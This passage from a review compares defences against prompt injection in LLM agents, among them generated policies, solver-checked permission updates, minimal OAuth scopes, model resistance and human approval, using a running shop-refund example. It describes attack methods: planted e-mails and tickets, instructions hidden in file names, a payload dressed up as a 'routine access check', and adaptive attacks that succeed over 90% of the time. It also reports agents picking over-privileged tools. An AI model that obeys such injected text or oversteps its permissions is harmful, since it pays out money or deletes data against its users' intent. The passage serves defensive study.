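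Fixed permissions can be broader than necessary, even when careful developers set them. Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with those that the connectors' tools needed, and found six cases of excess. ChatGPT's Gmail connector only offered tools for reading mail but requested permissions that also covered changing and deleting it. Those permissions allowed 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The vendors may have corrected this since 2025.

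### Rules drafted from the user's request

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, uses a language model to write a new policy for each task. The model is given the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has marked as trusted, such as the date and file names, but not the contents of e-mails or files. For each tool, it decides whether the agent may use it, writes a pattern that each argument must match, and gives a reason in plain English. Ordinary code then checks every call against the policy. If the user asks for replies to urgent work e-mails, the policy allows sending mail to work addresses and forbids deleting mail.

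With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks, about as many as under the permissive rule. It refused to forward the security reports unless the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent e-mails. The security test used only one planted e-mail, so it shows that the method can work but doesn't measure how often.

A generated rule can also contain an ordinary programming mistake. In the paper's own example, the recipient pattern matches "@work.com" anywhere in the address, so it would also accept mallory@work.com.attacker.example. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest replacing such patterns with a simpler rule language.

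Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the policy change while the agent works. Suppose Ben asks the assistant to do what his manager's message says:

1. A model reads Ben's request and the list of tools, and writes a first policy. The assistant may open that message and do nothing else.
2. The message asks for a summary of today's tickets, to go to the warehouse. The model proposes a wider policy that also allows reading tickets and writing to the warehouse.
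3. A solver, which is a program that decides logical formulas, compares the two policies. This one allows more than before, so it takes effect only if someone approves it.
4. The assistant reads the tickets, including Mallory's demand for a refund. If her text also persuades the model to add the refund tool to the policy, the solver detects the wider policy and holds it for approval.

If A(P) is the set of calls that a policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

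A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This applies the subset rule for delegation to one agent over time. It catches swaps as well as additions. If the model replaces the warehouse's address with Mallory's, the new policy still lists one address, but it allows a call that the old policy didn't.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and left the agent about as useful as before. On another benchmark, ASB, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

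In these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every wider policy automatically to simulate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the 1.0% mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote and revised the rules. The first policy, without later changes, already reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. Refusing every wider policy gave slightly better protection than approving them all, but the agent completed fewer tasks. Only 6% of the proposed changes widened the policy, so a person would seldom have to decide.

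### Whether a model can write its own limits

Mellafe Zuvic calls it circular for a model to write or widen the permissions for its own calls, because the text that corrupts the call could corrupt the permission too. The risk depends on what the model has read when it writes the policy. Mallory has a way to influence the policy if the model has read her ticket, but not if it has read only Ben's request.

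*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this criticism of Progent's updates and recommends that a separate model evaluate them. That would help if the separate model never saw the ticket, but if it did, Mallory could address her text to both models. Progent's solver is a better safeguard because it compares sets of calls and doesn't interpret the ticket. But it can't determine whether a wider policy is justified, so whoever approves the policy has to decide that.

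Conseca avoids the problem by never updating a policy from untrusted text. Like CaMeL, it therefore has trouble with requests such as Ben's, where the manager's message determines what the assistant must do. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) takes the same approach for coding agents. Before the agent has any text from the project, software turns a prediction of what the task will need into a ceiling on rights, and sub-agents can receive only rights within it. If the prediction omits something the task needs, the agent can't finish.

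Trusted context can also be a weak point. Conseca's prototype trusts file and directory names. If the shop saves attachments under the names customers gave them, Mallory can put an instruction in a file name. Tsai and Bagdasarian raise the same worry about long e-mail addresses and leave the developer to decide what to trust.

Models also draft rules that are too permissive when nobody is attacking them. Zhu and colleagues gave five models an agent's plan and a service's list of permissions, and asked for the smallest set that would cover the plan. The three commercial models found it in 70–83% of cases, and the two open ones in 20–34%. For plans that spanned several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed an average of 12% more operations than necessary, and Qwen3-30B's allowed more than twice as many as necessary. Agents also choose tools with more privilege than they need. *Towards Elastic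 Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents did this over 30% of the time.

None of these systems protects Ana when Mallory is the user, because they all trust the user's request. A policy drafted from "show me order 4471" allows the assistant to read order 4471, so the order service still has to check who is asking.

Circularity matters less when an administrator has a model translate a plain sentence, such as "refunds over 50 euros need a manager", into a formal rule once, before any customer has written anything. The rule could be in Cedar, a language for authorization policies. The danger here is a bad translation, which the shop can look for by running last month's refunds through the new rule or by having a solver search for a refund over 50 euros that the rule would allow without a manager. Mellafe Zuvic would forbid this too,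 which seems too strict for a rule that a person has read and tested.

### Computing the permission from the plan

MiniScope doesn't have a model write rules at all. The agent submits its plan, a list of the calls it intends to make, and a solver calculates which of the service's existing OAuth scopes to request. Each scope v gets a variable x_v, which is 1 if the agent should receive the scope and 0 if not. The solver then finds the values that

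minimize Σ cost(v) · x_v

while making sure that at least one chosen scope covers each planned call. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. If the agent doesn't yet have a chosen scope, MiniScope asks the user, who can allow it once, for the session or permanently, or refuse. The calculation and the checks added only 1–6% to the running time.

The number of operations is a crude measure of danger. Suppose the shop's order service allows a program to read an address under either of two scopes. One covers twelve ways of reading orders, and the other covers only reading the address and changing it. The solver would choose the second because it covers fewer operations, even though it lets the program change the address. Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem in Google Calendar. The scope for reading only public events covers more operations than the scope for reading all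 events, so MiniScope treats access to all events as the smaller permission. They allow for other measures, which could fix this. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether more than one set of scopes can have the lowest score. If two sets tie, the method gives no reason to prefer the safer one.

The solver also takes the plan as given, although the model that wrote it may have read untrusted text. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an e-mail, and the e-mail contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope asks for full access to the user's Gmail. The user refuses, and the task ends without a reply. The permission request made the attack visible, but the user had to recognise it. Once Ben has granted the scope for refunds, Mallory's refund needs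 no new permission, so Ben sees no prompt. Zhu and colleagues say that MiniScope's guarantees do not cover such attacks.

### The model's own resistance

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in the text that its tools return. The training requires no policy from the shop, and it can work for requests that nobody foresaw. It also applies to the model's replies, which Progent doesn't control.

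Models have become better at resisting prompt injection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, states that fixed attack texts had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. It also reports that less than 1% of attacks carried over from the Gray Swan arena, a public contest in writing injections, succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But those attacks are old, and nobody adapted them to the newer models.

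*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences with attacks that adapted to them. Some of the defences were against injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around a model's safeguards. The attacks repeatedly wrote a text, tried it, scored the result and used the score to write a better one. Software did most of this, but more than 500 people also took part in a contest. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

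Two of the twelve defences work by changing the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95%. One successful attack presented the attacker's actions as a routine access check that the agent had to complete before doing the user's task. Nasr and colleagues mostly reused each defence's own test, so the percentages for the twelve defences can't be compared. They also don't measure how models from 2026 would do.

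Kurakin and colleagues attacked newer models in 100 invented scenarios. In each, the attacker tried to get the model to make a harmless call unrelated to the user's task, such as logging a health reading while booking a tutor. A model can refuse a harmful call just by recognising the harm, even if it would obey other injected text, so harmful calls would not have shown whether it resists injection. The attacker was a group of AI agents that tried texts, saw the model's response and a score for each, and shared notes.

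Even the most resistant models followed some of the texts from the strongest versions of this attacker. The open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash resisted poorly, although they do well on ordinary benchmarks. Every target did worse when the attacker used a more capable model, so a model's resistance figure may become outdated even if the model doesn't change.

The test was harsher than real use in some respects. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google runs outside the model, and their attacker got a score for near misses, which a real attacker usually doesn't. But Mallory could rent the same model, build an imitation of the shop's assistant, and try texts on it until one worked. She would then send the shop only one ticket, so a limit on tickets per customer wouldn't help.

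### Why a low failure rate adds up

*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, uses 21 scenarios in which the attacker sees earlier replies and changes its approach. The defending model treats each attempt as new, as would an assistant that opens every ticket in a fresh session. On the first attempt, 0–1% of attacks succeeded.

A shop might accept 1%, but Mallory can send more than one ticket. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

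1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If each malicious ticket has a 1% chance of succeeding, Mallory has an even chance of at least one success after 69 tickets. A fixed rule, such as paying refunds only to the original card, doesn't weaken with repeated attempts.

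The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If Mallory keeps sending the same ticket, the attempts aren't independent, because a model that ignored it once will probably ignore it again. Her chances then grow more slowly than in the table. If she learns from each failure, her chances grow faster.

The average number of successes is n × p whether or not the attempts are independent. If she sends one ticket to each of 10,000 shops and each has a 0.1% chance of paying, she will get ten refunds on average. If all the shops use the same model, though, the actual number may be much further from ten, because a text that works on one will tend to work on many.

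A model's own resistance to attacks is still useful alongside another control. In Shi and colleagues' tests, 6.8% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 with no added defence, and adding Progent reduced this to 0.5%.

### Asking the person

Ben knows better than any rule or model what he meant by "justified". Zhu and colleagues describe how often products ask the user for approval. Claude shows the function and its arguments for every call to a custom MCP server. Codex runs low-risk operations without asking, but asks about risky ones, such as network access. Connectors for services like Gmail usually ask once, when the user sets them up. Agents that people build themselves often have no approval prompts.

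If the assistant makes 200 calls a day and Ben spends ten seconds on a prompt for each, he loses 33 minutes a day, which helps explain why users choose "always allow". To estimate how often MiniScope would prompt users, Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests, about 500 in all. Between 18% and 60% of them led to a prompt, depending on the kind of user. That is 90 to 300 prompts, or one to three a day for a single application.

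But the simulated users were programs, which don't get tired. Some followed a fixed habit, such as always allowing read-only access, and a language model played another. Shi and colleagues report that no attacks succeeded when a person reviewed Progent's policies, but they assumed a reviewer who would always reject a malicious address and never allow payments to arbitrary recipients. The simulation therefore measures how often software interrupts people, and the perfect score shows what an ideally attentive reviewer could achieve. Neither result shows how often a busy employee would approve Mallory's refund without reading the prompt.

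The shop also can't assume that Ben's mistakes are independent of the model's. The fake access check in Nasr and colleagues' example might look routine to a person too. If the assistant explains its call by repeating Mallory's story, the same text can mislead both Ben and the model.

A product can replace some approval prompts with automatic review. Progent lets its operator approve wider policies automatically for certain tools, such as those that only read trusted local data. This approval is again a fixed rule, about as reliable as the person who wrote it. A product can also use software that looks for injected text, but the three detectors Shi and colleagues tried on AgentDojo all missed many attacks and raised many false alarms.

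A language model can also act as the reviewer, but if it reads the ticket, Mallory can try to persuade it as well. Showing it only Ben's request and the proposed call would be safer, though Mallory might still get a message through in one of the call's arguments, such as the stated reason for a refund. Progent takes a similar precaution before it changes a policy, by having a model decide whether a change could be needed without seeing what the tool returned.

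Better prompts would help where a person has to decide. MiniScope describes a permission with the short text in the service's documentation, and "full access to your Gmail" doesn't tell users which message the agent wants to delete. For Mallory's refund, a useful prompt could look like this:

```
Refund:            400.00 EUR on order 5208
Customer paid:     40.00 EUR
Pay to:            new account, not the original card
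Account came from: ticket 731, written by a customer
You asked for:     "Summarize today's tickets"
Can be undone:     no

[ Refuse and continue ]   [ Approve ]   [ Stop task ]
```

The amount and the account come from the actual call, and the price comes from the order database. The line showing the account number's source requires labels like those in FIDES, but it may be the most useful line, because Ben can see from it that a customer chose the account. Ordinary code should write the whole prompt, for the same reason as with approvals on a phone. Ben also needs a way to refuse the refund and still get his summary, because he has a reason to approve if refusing ends the task, as in MiniScope's example.

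### A test that compares all four

The published results can't be ranked because the studies used different methods. Tsai and Bagdasarian used 20 tasks of their own, while Shi and colleagues used AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues measured permissions and prompts without running attacks, and Kurakin and colleagues tested models without the protections around them. A fair comparison would use the same agent, tools and tasks for all four approaches.

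The tasks should range from fixed jobs to open-ended ones, including some where a document determines the steps and some where the user requests something they have no right to. The administrator should finish the fixed rules before seeing the tasks, so that the rules aren't fitted to the test. The hours spent writing the rules should count as a drawback, as should the time people spend on prompts.

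In tests of these controls, the attacker should know which one is in place and adapt to it, for example by misleading the model that drafts the policy or the person who approves the call. Researchers should report results after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, along with how many legitimate tasks each control blocked. They would need more scenarios than most studies have used. If no attack succeeds in 100 independent scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 scenarios with no successful attack.

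Human approval takes the most effort to test, because people who expect an attack read more carefully. Employees would have to do their normal work while harmless imitations of attacks appeared rarely among the real approval prompts. If one prompt in 200 is an imitation, researchers need 20,000 prompts to observe 100 decisions about imitations. Fifty employees who each answer 20 prompts a day would take 20 working days to answer that many.

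The test should also include combinations of these methods. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a fixed ceiling for each role, a classifier that narrows it for the task, and a list of permissions that no agent may hold at the same time. For the shop, the ceiling could limit refunds to the original card, a drafted rule could limit each session to the tickets Ben named, and Ben could decide on refunds that depend on a customer's word. Testing each part alone and then all of them together would show whether the drafted rule blocks anything that the ceiling misses, and whether Ben reads prompts more carefully when he gets only a few.
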